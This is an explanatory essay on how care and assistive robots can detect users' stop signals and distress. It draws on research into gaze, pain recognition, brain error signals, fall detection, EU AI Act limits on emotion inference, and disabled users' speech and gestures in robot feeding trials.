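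But a phone is easy to ignore because the robot couldn't serve it. EDITH might fail a harder test in which people stare at a muffin they don't want. The prompt that the team published in June lists "gaze fixation on new targets" among the interventions the first model should detect. It also includes an instruction to rely on visual cues when there is no speech. A long look could therefore add a task that nobody asked for, which is another case of the Midas touch problem.

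EDITH also has no way to cancel a task. The same prompt instructs the model to detect remarks such as "forget about that", but it only allows the model to add subtasks or leave the queue unchanged. Because the model processes the video every eight seconds, it may also process a remark several seconds late. These limits are tolerable when the task involves muffins, but a care robot built this way would need a separate way to receive "stop".

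### What a car does with a driver's gaze

Car regulators use gaze more cautiously. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must detect whether the driver is attentive, which means looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or having their head turned mainly towards the driving task. Manufacturers may use other criteria that are equally safe.

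Looking at the road doesn't give the driver control. To take over, the driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control, which makers must protect against accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If the car has asked the driver to take over, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive.

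If the driver doesn't respond to the request, the car starts slowing to a stop, regardless of where the driver is looking. It normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

Gaze also affects whether the car treats a turn of the steering wheel as a command. A turn overrides the system only above a certain force and duration, and makers must set this threshold partly according to how attentive the driver is. The same nudge could count as steering if the driver is watching the road, but as an accidental bump from a knee if they are looking at a screen.

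Gaze does not appear in the rules on braking. Braking harder than the system must override its control of speed, while pressing the accelerator may, but need not, do so. Here too, the rules make it easier to slow a machine down than to speed it up, though the system may suppress any input that would cause an imminent collision.

These provisions seem to be current. The United Nations has since adopted four supplements to this version, but their summaries don't mention attentiveness. The fourth supplement concerns lane changes and terminology (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025).

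The European Union requires new cars to have a system that monitors where the driver is looking and warns them if they are distracted. A false alarm annoys the driver but doesn't change the car's course.

Gaze is unusually informative in a car because a driver should be looking at only a few places. It is less informative when a person is being helped out of a chair, because there is no equivalent place they should be looking.

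### When the user looks away

A user being lifted by a care robot may look away from it halfway through and say "keep going". They may look away because they are in pain or want the lift to end, or because they are looking for the armrest, checking where their feet are, or glancing at someone who has come in. Being lifted by a machine can also be embarrassing, and many people look away when a nurse handles them too.

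How much the look should change the robot's mind depends on how much more often people look away when they want to stop than when they don't. Suppose that 5 per cent of users want to stop at this point, that 70 per cent of them look away, and that 60 per cent of the users who want to continue look away as well. These figures are invented, but they show the difficulty:

probability of wanting to stop, given a look away = (0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.06

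Looking away raises the probability that the user wants the robot to stop from 5 per cent to about 6. A robot that stopped whenever somebody looked away would interrupt about 60 per cent of all lifts, and about 94 per cent of those stops would be unwanted. Users would soon learn to keep their eyes on the robot to get out of the chair, which would be unpleasant and would make their gaze even less informative.

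An averted gaze shouldn't override "keep going" by itself, but the robot can still use it. If the user is looking at a walking frame, the robot can help them stand up facing it. To check that they are all right, the robot should ask aloud, because they won't see a message on its screen while looking away.

A person who raises a palm while looking straight at the robot very probably means "stop", but one who is looking at the armrest may be reaching for it. The robot should pause in both cases, because people don't always look at what they are trying to stop.

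A care robot will often be unable to tell where its user is looking. EDITH's users wore glasses that tracked their eyes. When Lee and colleagues replaced the first-person video with the view from the robot's own cameras, success dropped sharply, and in the tool task the model could not reliably identify which tool the person wanted. Few people will put on smart glasses whenever they need help getting out of a chair, so the robot may have to judge from the angle of the head. But a user whose head is turned away may still be watching the robot from the corner of an eye.

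## Pain, fear and other signs of distress

Most signs that someone is hurt or frightened, such as a gasp while being lifted, are cues rather than commands. A robot that responded only to commands would ignore them, even when they were the first evidence of an injury.

Reflexes such as flinches and gasps appear fastest. After a sudden loud noise, people begin to blink within about a twentieth of a second, long before they could decide to. A reflex suggests that something has startled or hurt the person, but doesn't show what it was.

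Expressions such as grimaces and tears last longer than a flinch, and people have some control over them. A person who doesn't want to worry their family may keep a straight face. Another may exaggerate a grimace to make a point, which makes it a form of communication, like a theatrical sigh. Tears are especially hard to interpret. A widow who cries while a robot lifts her may be in pain, or she may be thinking of the husband who used to help her up.

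A fall or collapse matters mainly because it changes what the person can do. A user who says "keep going" assumes that their legs will hold. If their knees buckle, the instruction no longer fits the situation, and the robot should support them or lower them into a chair.

The brain also responds when a person notices a mistake. Scalp electrodes can detect this response, called an error-related potential, in roughly the half second after someone sees a robot do something wrong. The response is involuntary and hard to suppress.

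### Whether distress should stop a robot

The argument for stopping even though the person gave no command goes roughly as follows:

1. A robot in contact with someone can hurt them before they have time to give a command.
2. Signs of distress are more common when something is wrong than when nothing is.
3. A robot can detect these signs accurately and early enough for a halt to help.
4. A brief halt does little harm if nothing was wrong.
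5. Therefore, a sign of distress should make the robot halt briefly, even if the person has just told it to continue.

A person being lifted by a robot can be injured before giving any command. To say "stop", a person has to notice the problem, decide to speak and get the word out, and pain can make speaking difficult. This matters less for a robot that carries dishes across a room, because people can usually keep out of its way.

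How strongly a sign indicates harm depends on the activity. A gasp is weak evidence of harm while a robot is lifting someone, but more worrying while it is combing their hair, because a gasp is less common then. People hardly ever collapse when nothing is wrong, so the robot needs very little other evidence before responding to a collapse.

A single brief halt does little harm if the person can sustain the position. But some people have arthritis that makes every lift hurt, and halting at each grimace would prolong the worst part. Many of them would rather finish the lift, just as people in physiotherapy often want to continue despite pain. The robot therefore has to keep the halt short and find out what the person wants, unless they have told it beforehand how to treat such signs.

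The most doubtful part of the argument is whether a robot can detect distress well enough. Two studies from 2025 seem to have opposite results on this.

### A robot that pauses and asks

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm built to detect people's reactions to its mistakes. Cameras filmed the user's face, and software measured its action units, the small movements that make up expressions, such as lowering a brow. A classifier then assessed from moment to moment whether a change in the face might be a reaction to an error. If it detected possible reactions for more than half of a four-second window, the system flagged a possible error. A language model also flagged remarks that might be reactions to an error but did not clearly report one.

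A flag counted only if the arm was moving or had moved in the past three seconds. The arm then paused and asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user said something was wrong, the robot apologised and carried out a pre-programmed correction. If nothing was wrong, the system temporarily required stronger evidence from the face before interrupting again. Users could also report an error in their own words at any time.

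The team compared this robot with one that relied entirely on users' reports. Twenty-eight people, 14 with each robot, did two tasks. In the assembly task, they built a bench from pipes that the arm fetched. The arm once failed to grasp a pipe and once brought the wrong one. In the packing task, they told the arm which box to put things in. It put a jar of nuts in with the office supplies and also stopped for seven seconds between the boxes while holding a pair of earbuds.

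| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, robot that watched for reactions | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| Average delay, robot that relied on reports | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Errors detected, robot that watched for reactions | 100% | 100% |
| Errors detected, robot that relied on reports | 100% | 91.7% |
| Share of errors that the watching robot detected from reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Average delay for those detections | 7.70 s | 5.44 s |
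| Average delay for users' reports to the watching robot | 9.77 s | 4.04 s |

The watching robot detected errors about two seconds sooner in both tasks, but only partly because it could read reactions. Its users also reported errors sooner than the other robot's users did. In the packing task, their reports came faster on average than the detections from reactions, though that difference may be due to chance. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged people to speak up. If so, asking how things are going could help even a robot that is poor at reading faces.

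Users could report whatever the robot missed, so the detection rate of 100 per cent does not show that it read faces reliably. The percentages for detection from reactions also probably represent fewer than 30 errors, most of which the robot detected from the face and the rest from speech.

Stiber and colleagues do not report how often the robot paused when nothing was wrong, which is the number a care robot's designer would most want to know. It could have happened once a session or every minute. They write that asking helped to filter out false alarms, and that participants took the unnecessary questions well. One said that being asked made the robot feel like a teammate. But each participant took part in only one session, which lasted 50 minutes on average, and people may find the questions tiresome after many lifts.

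The design is still worth copying because people may not report a robot's errors unless it asks. One participant had not planned to report an error because they weren't sure the robot could fix it, but did so when the robot asked. Another said, "I feel uncomfortable saying that it did something wrong". A care robot's user may be just as reluctant to complain, especially if they depend on it.

Some details would have to change for a robot that lifts people. A flinch lasts less than a second, so a system that needs more than two seconds of reaction would probably miss it. An average delay of five to nine seconds is also too long during a lift. If a user says "I'm fine" out of pride, the robot should not become less sensitive to the next grimace, at least until the lift is over.

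### When people show nothing

Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had much less success with faces. They used recordings of 40 people who each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The conversations followed scripts in which the robot sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or said something irrelevant. After replying to each thing the robot said, participants pressed a button to say whether it had been a mistake.

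The button is a strength of the study because it let the people in the conversation judge for themselves whether there had been a mistake. Earlier researchers mostly relied on outside observers or assumed that people noticed every planned mistake. The participants marked 27.2 per cent of about 2,600 exchanges as containing a mistake.

The team trained several models to identify those exchanges from silent video of the participant's face. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exchange with a mistake than to one without. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.48, so none beat chance, although the paper's abstract describes the performance as barely above chance.

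To check that their method could work, Janssens and colleagues tried it on 139 short clips from an online library, in which people looked either neutral or unmistakably confused. The AUC rose to 0.78, so the models could recognise confusion when people made it obvious.

They also asked 17 people to watch 20 of the original exchanges without sound. Six contained a mistake, and the raters recognised half of these on average. They classified 56 per cent of all the clips correctly, whereas someone who answered "no mistake" every time would have got 70 per cent, the same as the best rater. The raters agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance. So better software might not have helped much, because many participants who noticed a mistake didn't show it in a way other people could see.

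People in pain may be more expressive than these participants, who probably expected some mistakes from the robot and faced no consequences from them. The button also gave participants another way to complain. The raters had no sound, so they could not hear sighs or gasps.

### A calm face is not consent

The two studies differ partly because their robots made different kinds of mistakes. A robot arm that brings the wrong pipe visibly holds up the work, while a robot that says too much about a recipe is only slightly odd, and a polite listener may not object. The arm could also ignore reactions that came when it had not recently moved, which is harder to do in a conversation.

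The software also had different tasks in the two studies. Janssens and colleagues' models had to classify each exchange from the face alone, and both misses and false alarms lowered their score. Stiber and colleagues' robot only had to pause when it detected a possible problem, and the user then decided whether there was one. Stiber and colleagues did not count unnecessary pauses, so even a robot that read faces fairly poorly could have done well on their measures by pausing often enough.

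The results are compatible, and both suggest that many people show little reaction when something goes wrong. In the assembly task, the robot learned of about three in five errors only because somebody reported them. Some of those people might have reacted visibly a moment later, but a robot that waited for people to look worried would have missed many of the others.

A calm face is weak evidence that a person is not in pain. Suppose that ten lifts in every hundred hurt, that half the people in pain show it, and that a tenth of the others look pained anyway. The robot will see 86 calm faces, five of them on people in pain. With these invented figures, a calm face lowers the probability of pain only from 10 per cent to about 6.

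A robot should not treat a calm face as permission to do anything it would not otherwise do. It should not speed up, skip a question it would normally ask, dismiss a raised palm, or resume after a "stop" just because the user looks relaxed. It can pause because the user grimaces, but it should not take the lack of a grimace as a reason to continue. This matters even more for people whose condition limits their facial movements.

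### How well machines recognise pain

Doctors usually find out how much something hurts by asking the patient. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the body's automatic responses, which carry information related to pain, from the patient's report, which identifies what they are experiencing. Automatic pain recognition is most useful for people who can't give that report.

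Most of the research uses video of the face, which requires no contact with the patient, according to *ReFace* (2026). A common way to score an expression adds up the action units associated with pain:

pain score = brow lowering + cheek raising or eyelid tightening + nose wrinkling or lip raising + eye closure

When there are two possible movements, the stronger one counts. Each of the first three terms ranges from 0 to 5 and eye closure is 0 or 1, so the maximum score is 16. *SynPAIN* (2025) is a collection of computer-generated faces. Software scored its faces in pain at 6.7 on average, other expressions at 4.3 and neutral faces at 2.9. These averages are in the right order, but a neutral face should score close to zero, and the gap between pain and other expressions is small.

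*SynPAIN* also includes a test of FaceReader, a commercial program, which failed to analyse 12.4 per cent of the faces showing pain but only 1.2 per cent of the neutral ones, probably because few public datasets contain pained expressions. Performance also varied with age, gender and skin tone. If the results hold for real patients, a robot with this weakness would fail to analyse its user's face about ten times as often when the user was in pain.

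Models detect severe pain more accurately than mild pain. In BioVid, a widely used dataset, volunteers received heat on the arm at several intensities. Models that use skin conductance and other bodily signals have typically distinguished the most painful heat from no pain about 80 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Models that use only the face have reached about 70 to 75 per cent. For the mildest painful heat, accuracy is often only slightly better than guessing.

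Performance during a lift would probably be worse. The volunteers sat still, and the researchers knew exactly when the heat began. Getting up from a chair raises the heart rate and makes people sweat whether or not it hurts, and effort can look very much like pain on the face. Clinical recordings are more realistic, but they can differ in ways other than pain. One study described by Ding, Liu and colleagues compared 78 surgical patients when they were free of pain before an operation and in moderate to severe pain afterwards. Patients have also taken different drugs and are differently tired before and after surgery, so a model could distinguish the recordings without recognising pain.

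Several lines of work could improve accuracy. *ReFace* divides the face into quarters before analysing it, which gave better results than analysing the whole face with the same number of pixels. Other researchers combine video with bodily signals. *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* (2026) attempts to adapt a model to an individual from a few examples, much as a robot could learn someone's normal tone of voice. Current systems are accurate enough for a care robot to ask the person a question, but not for it to override "keep going" for more than a moment.

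### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

Error-related potentials might reveal an objection from someone who neither speaks nor moves, but researchers have mostly used them to train robots. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses recordings from 12 people who wore 32 electrodes while they watched a robot make unexpected movements. The researchers repeatedly trained a classifier on 11 of them and tested it on the other, to see whether it would work for somebody new. They then used the classifier to simulate a person's feedback while a robot learned.

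*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) applies the same idea to a seven-joint robot arm that had to reach around obstacles. The arm learned faster with the brain signals than when it was rewarded only for success. This is encouraging for training but is weak evidence that the signals would work for emergency stops. A robot can learn from feedback that is often wrong, because the mistakes partly average out over many attempts, but a decision to halt may depend on a single response.

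In laboratory experiments, classifiers have typically identified single responses correctly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But researchers usually choose which moments the classifier analyses. In the recordings from 12 people, for example, they aligned each two-second segment with the robot's action. A care robot would have to check continuously, because pain or alarm can begin at any point in a lift. If it wrongly detected an error in 20 per cent of two-second segments, it would raise about six false alarms in a one-minute lift.

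In 2018, Joseph DelPreto and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used such an imperfect signal to supervise a robot as it moved towards one of several targets. If the brain activity of a person watching suggested a mistake, the robot halted, and the person chose the right target with a hand gesture that sensors picked up from the forearm muscles. The robot chose correctly 70 per cent of the time by itself and over 97 per cent of the time with supervision. As in pause-and-ask, the involuntary signal only interrupted the robot, and the person used a deliberate one to direct it.

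Some brain signals are commands, even though nobody else can see them. In *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (2025), people controlled a robot by deliberately imagining movements, which software recognised with 93.1 per cent accuracy. At the reported 14.8 bits per minute, a yes or no takes about four seconds, so pressing a button would be better for anyone who can.

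### Watches and phones that call for help

Millions of people already own a device that acts on involuntary signs of distress. Apple introduced fall detection on its watches in 2018. When the watch's motion sensors register a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and offers to call the emergency services. If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for an answer instead of calling automatically. If the wearer stays still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown and then calls.

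Apple added crash detection to its phones and watches in 2022. After what seems to be a severe car crash, the phone displays an alert and calls emergency services about 20 seconds later unless someone cancels the call.

Both features ask before they act, but they treat silence as a request for help, because someone who is unconscious can't answer. A care robot needs a similar rule. If it pauses, asks "Are you all right?" and gets no answer, it should bring the user to a safe position, ask again, and then call someone, rather than resume the lift or wait indefinitely.

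Crash detection soon became known for false calls, set off by roller coasters and skiers. The *New York Times* reported that emergency services in Summit County, Colorado, received 185 automated crash calls between 13 and 22 January 2023. In Nagano, Japan, a fire department counted 134 false calls among 919 over about five weeks that winter, mostly from skiers' phones. A tumble on a slope can resemble a car crash to a motion sensor. The skiers could have cancelled the calls, but many didn't notice the countdown through their thick clothing. Similarly, a robot's spoken question won't help a user who has taken out their hearing aids.

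Apple has adjusted its software to reduce false emergency calls, and few people would argue for removing automatic calling. In December 2022, a car fell about 300 feet into a canyon in California's Angeles National Forest, where there was no mobile coverage. A phone detected the crash and contacted the emergency services by satellite, and a helicopter rescued the two people inside. In 2019, a 67-year-old Norwegian fell in his bathroom at night, and his watch called for help.

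Rescues like these show that detection can save lives, but not how often it fails, because missed falls rarely make the news. Calling for help still risks less harm than not calling, because a missed fall can leave someone on the floor for days, while a false call wastes a dispatcher's time, though that adds up over hundreds of calls.

A robot that may be causing an injury has to pause before it asks any questions, unlike a watch, which can ask before it acts because the fall has already happened.

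### What European law lets a machine infer

A robot that detects distress may also be inferring emotions. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless they are intended for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban reflects the unequal power between employers and workers, as well as doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

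The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the Commission interprets as including faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and brain recordings. An employer could not use a headset to find out which workers were frustrated with a robot.

Pain and fatigue are outside the ban because the Act classes them as physical states. Software may also detect obvious expressions or movements, such as a frown or a raised voice, but it may not infer from them that a worker is angry. A factory robot that halts when someone cries out in pain therefore seems lawful, and so does one that halts at any sudden shout.

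Flinches are harder to classify because a worker may flinch from pain, which is outside the ban, or from surprise, which is on the Act's list of emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* criticises the guidelines for leaving this distinction unclear. A maker can largely avoid the problem by having the flinch itself trigger the halt, as with an enabling switch, without using software to infer what the worker feels.

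How the Act treats intentions could matter even more to robot makers. The ban mentions only emotions, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions, and the Commission reads the ban as covering both. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this unsettled. On the Commission's reading, a robot that infers from a worker's face that they want it to stop would need the safety exception. Read literally, the rule could also require the exception for a robot that recognises a raised palm. The drafters probably did not want this, because someone who raises a palm on purpose is openly communicating an intention.

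The safety exception protects life and health but not property, and the employer must first consider less intrusive means, which for a robot could include a light curtain or a pressure limit. General monitoring of stress remains prohibited, but the European Commission accepts that an employer may measure stress or lapses in concentration where they pose a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines, if the data are used for nothing else. An employer could therefore have a robot slow down when the person beside it seems frightened, but could not record who gets frightened.

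The guidelines list care robots among the medical systems outside the ban. But a robot that watches a care home's residents will inevitably film the staff too, so the operator must take precautions against analysing the staff's emotions.

Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but counts as high-risk, which brings additional duties such as human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give two examples. A car that safely stops itself when it detects that its driver is drowsy or suddenly ill is not high-risk on this ground, because it detects physical states. A smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood is high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. A care robot that pauses when it detects pain resembles the car, while one that tries to cheer up a sad user resembles the watch.

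The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged. Its new prohibitions concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment also reduced the number of AI Act duties that apply to products under the Machinery Regulation.

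In a press release, the European Commission (2026) confirmed that organisations must inform people who are exposed to emotion recognition. This duty was not postponed, and the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as the date from which it applies.

A California bill, AB 1883, would also prohibit employers from using AI to infer workers' emotional states, according to *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026). *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reports that collecting neural data also faces a ban, which could rule out workplace headsets that detect error-related potentials.

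## People whose signals differ from what the machine expects

Many of the people who most need a care robot speak, move or show pain in ways that its software was not built to recognise. The robot can miss a command, such as a slurred "stop", or obey an involuntary movement, such as a spasm that looks like a raised palm.

### Speech

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, strokes and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Current recognisers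 stay below 5 per cent on typical speech. The leading services had error rates of 1 to 2 per cent for the two people with mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51 per cent for the four with severe dysarthria. The sample is very small and newer models have replaced several of those tested, but a gap this large is unlikely to have closed completely.

Training speech recognisers on impaired speech greatly reduces their errors. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used over 400 hours of speech from more than 500 people. The best system had an error rate of 8.11 per cent on speakers who were not in its training data, compared with 17.82 per cent for an off-the-shelf model. About three quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's. The winner's average error rate for these speakers was 9.6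 per cent, but the standard deviation was 14 percentage points, so it must have performed very badly for some of them.

The word error rate also counts all mistakes equally, even if some change the meaning more than others. When someone in the competition asked "how do you spell exercise", one system produced "how do you feel exercise", with one word wrong out of five. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which has twice the error rate but keeps the meaning. Dropping "don't" from "don't lift me yet" would count as only one error, even though it would remove the instruction to wait.

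*STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five types of stuttering: blocks, prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. During a block the person is trying to speak but no sound comes out, so a recogniser may treat the silence as the end of the command. Repeated words are risky if each "up" raises a bed by a few centimetres, because someone who says "up, up, up" may be making a single request. In 2023, Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple recorded 91 people who stutter and found that a consumer recogniser got 25.4 per cent of their words wrong. Adjustments reduced this to 9.9 per cent and made the system cut people off far less often. Accommodating stuttering need not make recognition worse for others, since in *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) a model trained on artificial stuttered speech improved on fluent speech too.

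Recognisers can also produce commands that nobody gave. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) cites evidence that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, occasionally transcribes whole phrases that the speaker never said. This happens more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

### Hands, faces and eyes

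A deaf person may sign "stop" in American Sign Language by bringing the edge of one hand down on the palm of the other, which looks nothing like a raised palm. Signers also use their faces for grammar. Lowered brows usually accompany questions such as "where?" and "why?", but many face-reading systems also count them toward a pain score. If a robot holds both of a signer's hands to help them up from a chair, they can't sign "stop". The robot should support another part of their body instead, and ask its questions on a screen they can see from the chair.

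Tremor can make a deliberate gesture hard to recognise. In Parkinson's disease, it typically shakes a resting hand four to six times a second. Essential tremor, which is more common, mostly appears when someone moves or holds a position, so it can affect a hand raised to say "stop". One participant in *HAT* (2022), a study of ways to control a robot, had essential tremor and sometimes shook while using the mouse. Software can filter out fast, regular shaking because deliberate arm movements are mostly slower, but this adds a delay. Filtering is less useful against a spasm, which may be one large movement and can push a robot's arm as hard as a deliberate shove.

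Parkinson's often reduces facial movement, slows the hands and makes the voice quiet. Zheng and colleagues describe the typical speech as flat in pitch and often breathy or even whispered. If a robot hurts a user with these symptoms while lifting them, their face may stay calm, their "stop" may be too quiet for the microphone, and their palm may rise too slowly for the robot to recognise the gesture in time. A robot that monitors the face, voice and hands could still miss that something is wrong, because the disease can affect all three.

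Many autistic people look at others' faces less than most people do, and some find eye contact distressing. A robot that required a look as well as a word before moving would often fail to respond to them. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dominic Trevisan and colleagues found that, on average, autistic people make facial expressions less often and more briefly, but not less intensely. Some autistic people flap their hands when excited or upset, which a robot could mistake for the violent waving that means "stop". Autistic people differ greatly from one another, so a diagnosis alone would be a poor reason to change a robot's settings.

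### Why one threshold does not suit everyone

Suppose a robot scores every arm movement from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a raised palm, and halts when the score passes a threshold. Ana has cerebral palsy. Her deliberately raised palm scores 0.9, but her involuntary movements score up to 0.7. Ben has weak arms, so his deliberately raised palm scores only 0.5, and his other movements stay below 0.2. No single threshold works for both. At 0.8, the robot ignores Ana's involuntary movements but misses every stop from Ben. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would let it detect Ben's stops, but it would then also halt for some of Ana's involuntary movements.

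The robot could use a threshold of 0.8 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, though at 0.8 it might miss a palm that Ana raises only halfway in a hurry. If a palm Carla raises deliberately scores 0.5 and her involuntary movements score 0.7, no threshold will work for her, and she needs a different signal.

Letting a robot stop on weak evidence is sensible for most people, but it causes the most trouble for people with frequent involuntary movements. If someone has spasms at random, on average one every two minutes, and a lift takes a minute, about 39 per cent of lifts will include at least one spasm. A robot that stopped at every spasm could leave this person worse off than one that ignored gestures and relied on a button they could press.

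### Robots that feed people

Robot-assisted feeding is a good test of these problems because the robot repeatedly moves a fork towards the face of someone who may be unable to push it away. It has to detect when the person is ready for a bite and when they have changed their mind.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for a feeding robot to time a bite. In the first, the robot asked people to open their mouths when ready, then brought the food all the way. In the second, it fed them every 45 seconds. The third, the team's own system, used a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat to predict the number of seconds until the next bite. The fork advanced if the prediction was below a threshold and otherwise stopped, so chewing, talking or a large head movement could hold off a bite without any command. Fifteen people without impairments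 tried all three methods, alone and in company. They judged the timing appropriate in 28 of 30 cases with the sensors, 26 with the open mouth and 21 with the fixed interval.

But people also opened their mouths as the fork approached, and that movement triggered a stop too. For its later trials in two disabled people's homes, the team made the robot finish its approach once the fork was within five centimetres of the mouth. This prevents the false alarms, but turning away to cough no longer stops the fork over those last five centimetres, so the user needs another way to stop it there.

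The two home users, a man with a spinal cord injury and a woman with multiple sclerosis, could choose how readily the fork advanced. He chose the most cautious setting and she chose the most assertive, and both found the timing appropriate. He said he felt "in control of the meal". She complained that human carers sometimes offered her food while she was talking. In recordings of six people without impairments, personal thresholds seemed to help less. Using each person's best threshold raised the software's agreement with that person's own choices from 66.8 to 70.0 per cent. The real gain could be even smaller, because the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same recordings. But a personal threshold should matter more for people whose movements are further from the average.

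The most detailed evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues. Two men paralysed by spinal cord injuries worked with them to develop the robot. The user chooses a piece of food in a web app, with whatever device they already use to control a phone or computer. By default, the robot waits for the user's input before it brings the food to their mouth. The user can pause it in the app, and it stops approaching the face if it meets a force of more than one newton, about the weight of a small apple.

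The emergency stop is a standard accessibility button, a switch that people with limited movement can plug into many devices, and it is mounted where the user can press it. In earlier research, somebody else often had to stop the robot, which works only while that person is watching. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes tests in which an experimenter was always present with the stop button. In the home trial in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018), the researchers trained the user's carer to stop the robot.

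Nanavati and colleagues tested their robot with six people in a cafeteria, offices and a conference room, and then for five days in the home of one of them, co-author Jonathan Ko. *RAF-HI* describes a different robot that fed two hospital inpatients with spinal cord injuries and accepted spoken commands.

| Trial | People | Meals | Attempts that picked up food | Bites brought within reach of the mouth |
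|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanavati and colleagues, campus | 6 | 6 | 65–88% | 94–100% |
| Nanavati and colleagues, home | 1 | 10 | At least 80% in 5 meals | At least 80% in 6 meals |
| *RAF-HI*, hospital | 2 | 8 | 88.4% | 87.4% |

The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) says that users in an earlier study considered about 80 per cent success at picking up food good enough. The trials report how well the robots handled food, but not how reliably they responded to a "stop".

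People sometimes gave commands they did not intend by tapping the wrong thing in the app. Those who used voice control or a mouth-operated joystick could not use it while chewing or talking, which is when someone might choke and most need to stop the robot. In Ko's home, the robot misidentified reflections on his forehead as a face, so a carer put a cap on him. When the lighting made face detection unreliable, Ko steered the fork himself because he did not want it "nearing my eyes". He also worked out a resting position from which a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth.

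Ko found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even though it took longer. One carer did the laundry while he ate, but thought the robot limited his diet too much. Another said that when Ko was in a rush, they had no time to set up the robot and fed him themselves. In the hospital trial, both patients reported a high workload and rated the robot's usability low, and staff or researchers had to intervene 36 times in eight meals.

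Fairman (2026), in *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device*, reports much higher satisfaction with a commercial robot that people operate with accessible switches. Fifty people enrolled in a one-week trial and 42 completed it: 15 disabled users, 14 carers and 13 professionals. The users' average usability score was 82.8 out of 100, compared with 47.5 in the hospital trial, and there were no injuries or malfunctions. The robot's maker ran the trial, which used an unvalidated measure of how well people could feed themselves. Still, a simple switch may suit many people better than a speech-controlled robot.

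### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to agree with each user on a small set of signals that they can produce reliably and seldom make by accident. *FEAST* (2025) describes a feeding robot that accepts head gestures, physical buttons or a web interface. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes wearable sensors that let people control a robot through muscles they can no longer move effectively. For someone who can move only their eyes, looking up could mean "stop". However, a substitute carer or a visitor won't know the agreed signals unless someone tells them, and the user has to remember them under stress. The signals also need regular review if the user has a progressive disease.

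Calibration adjusts the software to the user's ordinary signals. Paulo Condado, who has cerebral palsy, used a few hundred recordings of his own voice to adapt Whisper. On 100 new utterances, the larger of the two models he and Lobo tested got 12 per cent of words wrong, down from 30. That is still about one word in eight, but a robot may need to recognise only ten words, which is much easier than transcribing a conversation. Condado and Lobo estimate that other people would need a few hours of labelled recordings and a couple of days of computing time. The recordings should include words spoken when the person is tired or out of breath.

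*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tries to make calibrating a robot's other settings easier for people with paralysis by letting them describe their preferences in ordinary language. Physical controls need calibration too. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, 2020), a pilot study of 20 people, found differences between people with and without spinal cord injuries, and between types of control. Settings based only on uninjured testers may therefore fit disabled users badly.

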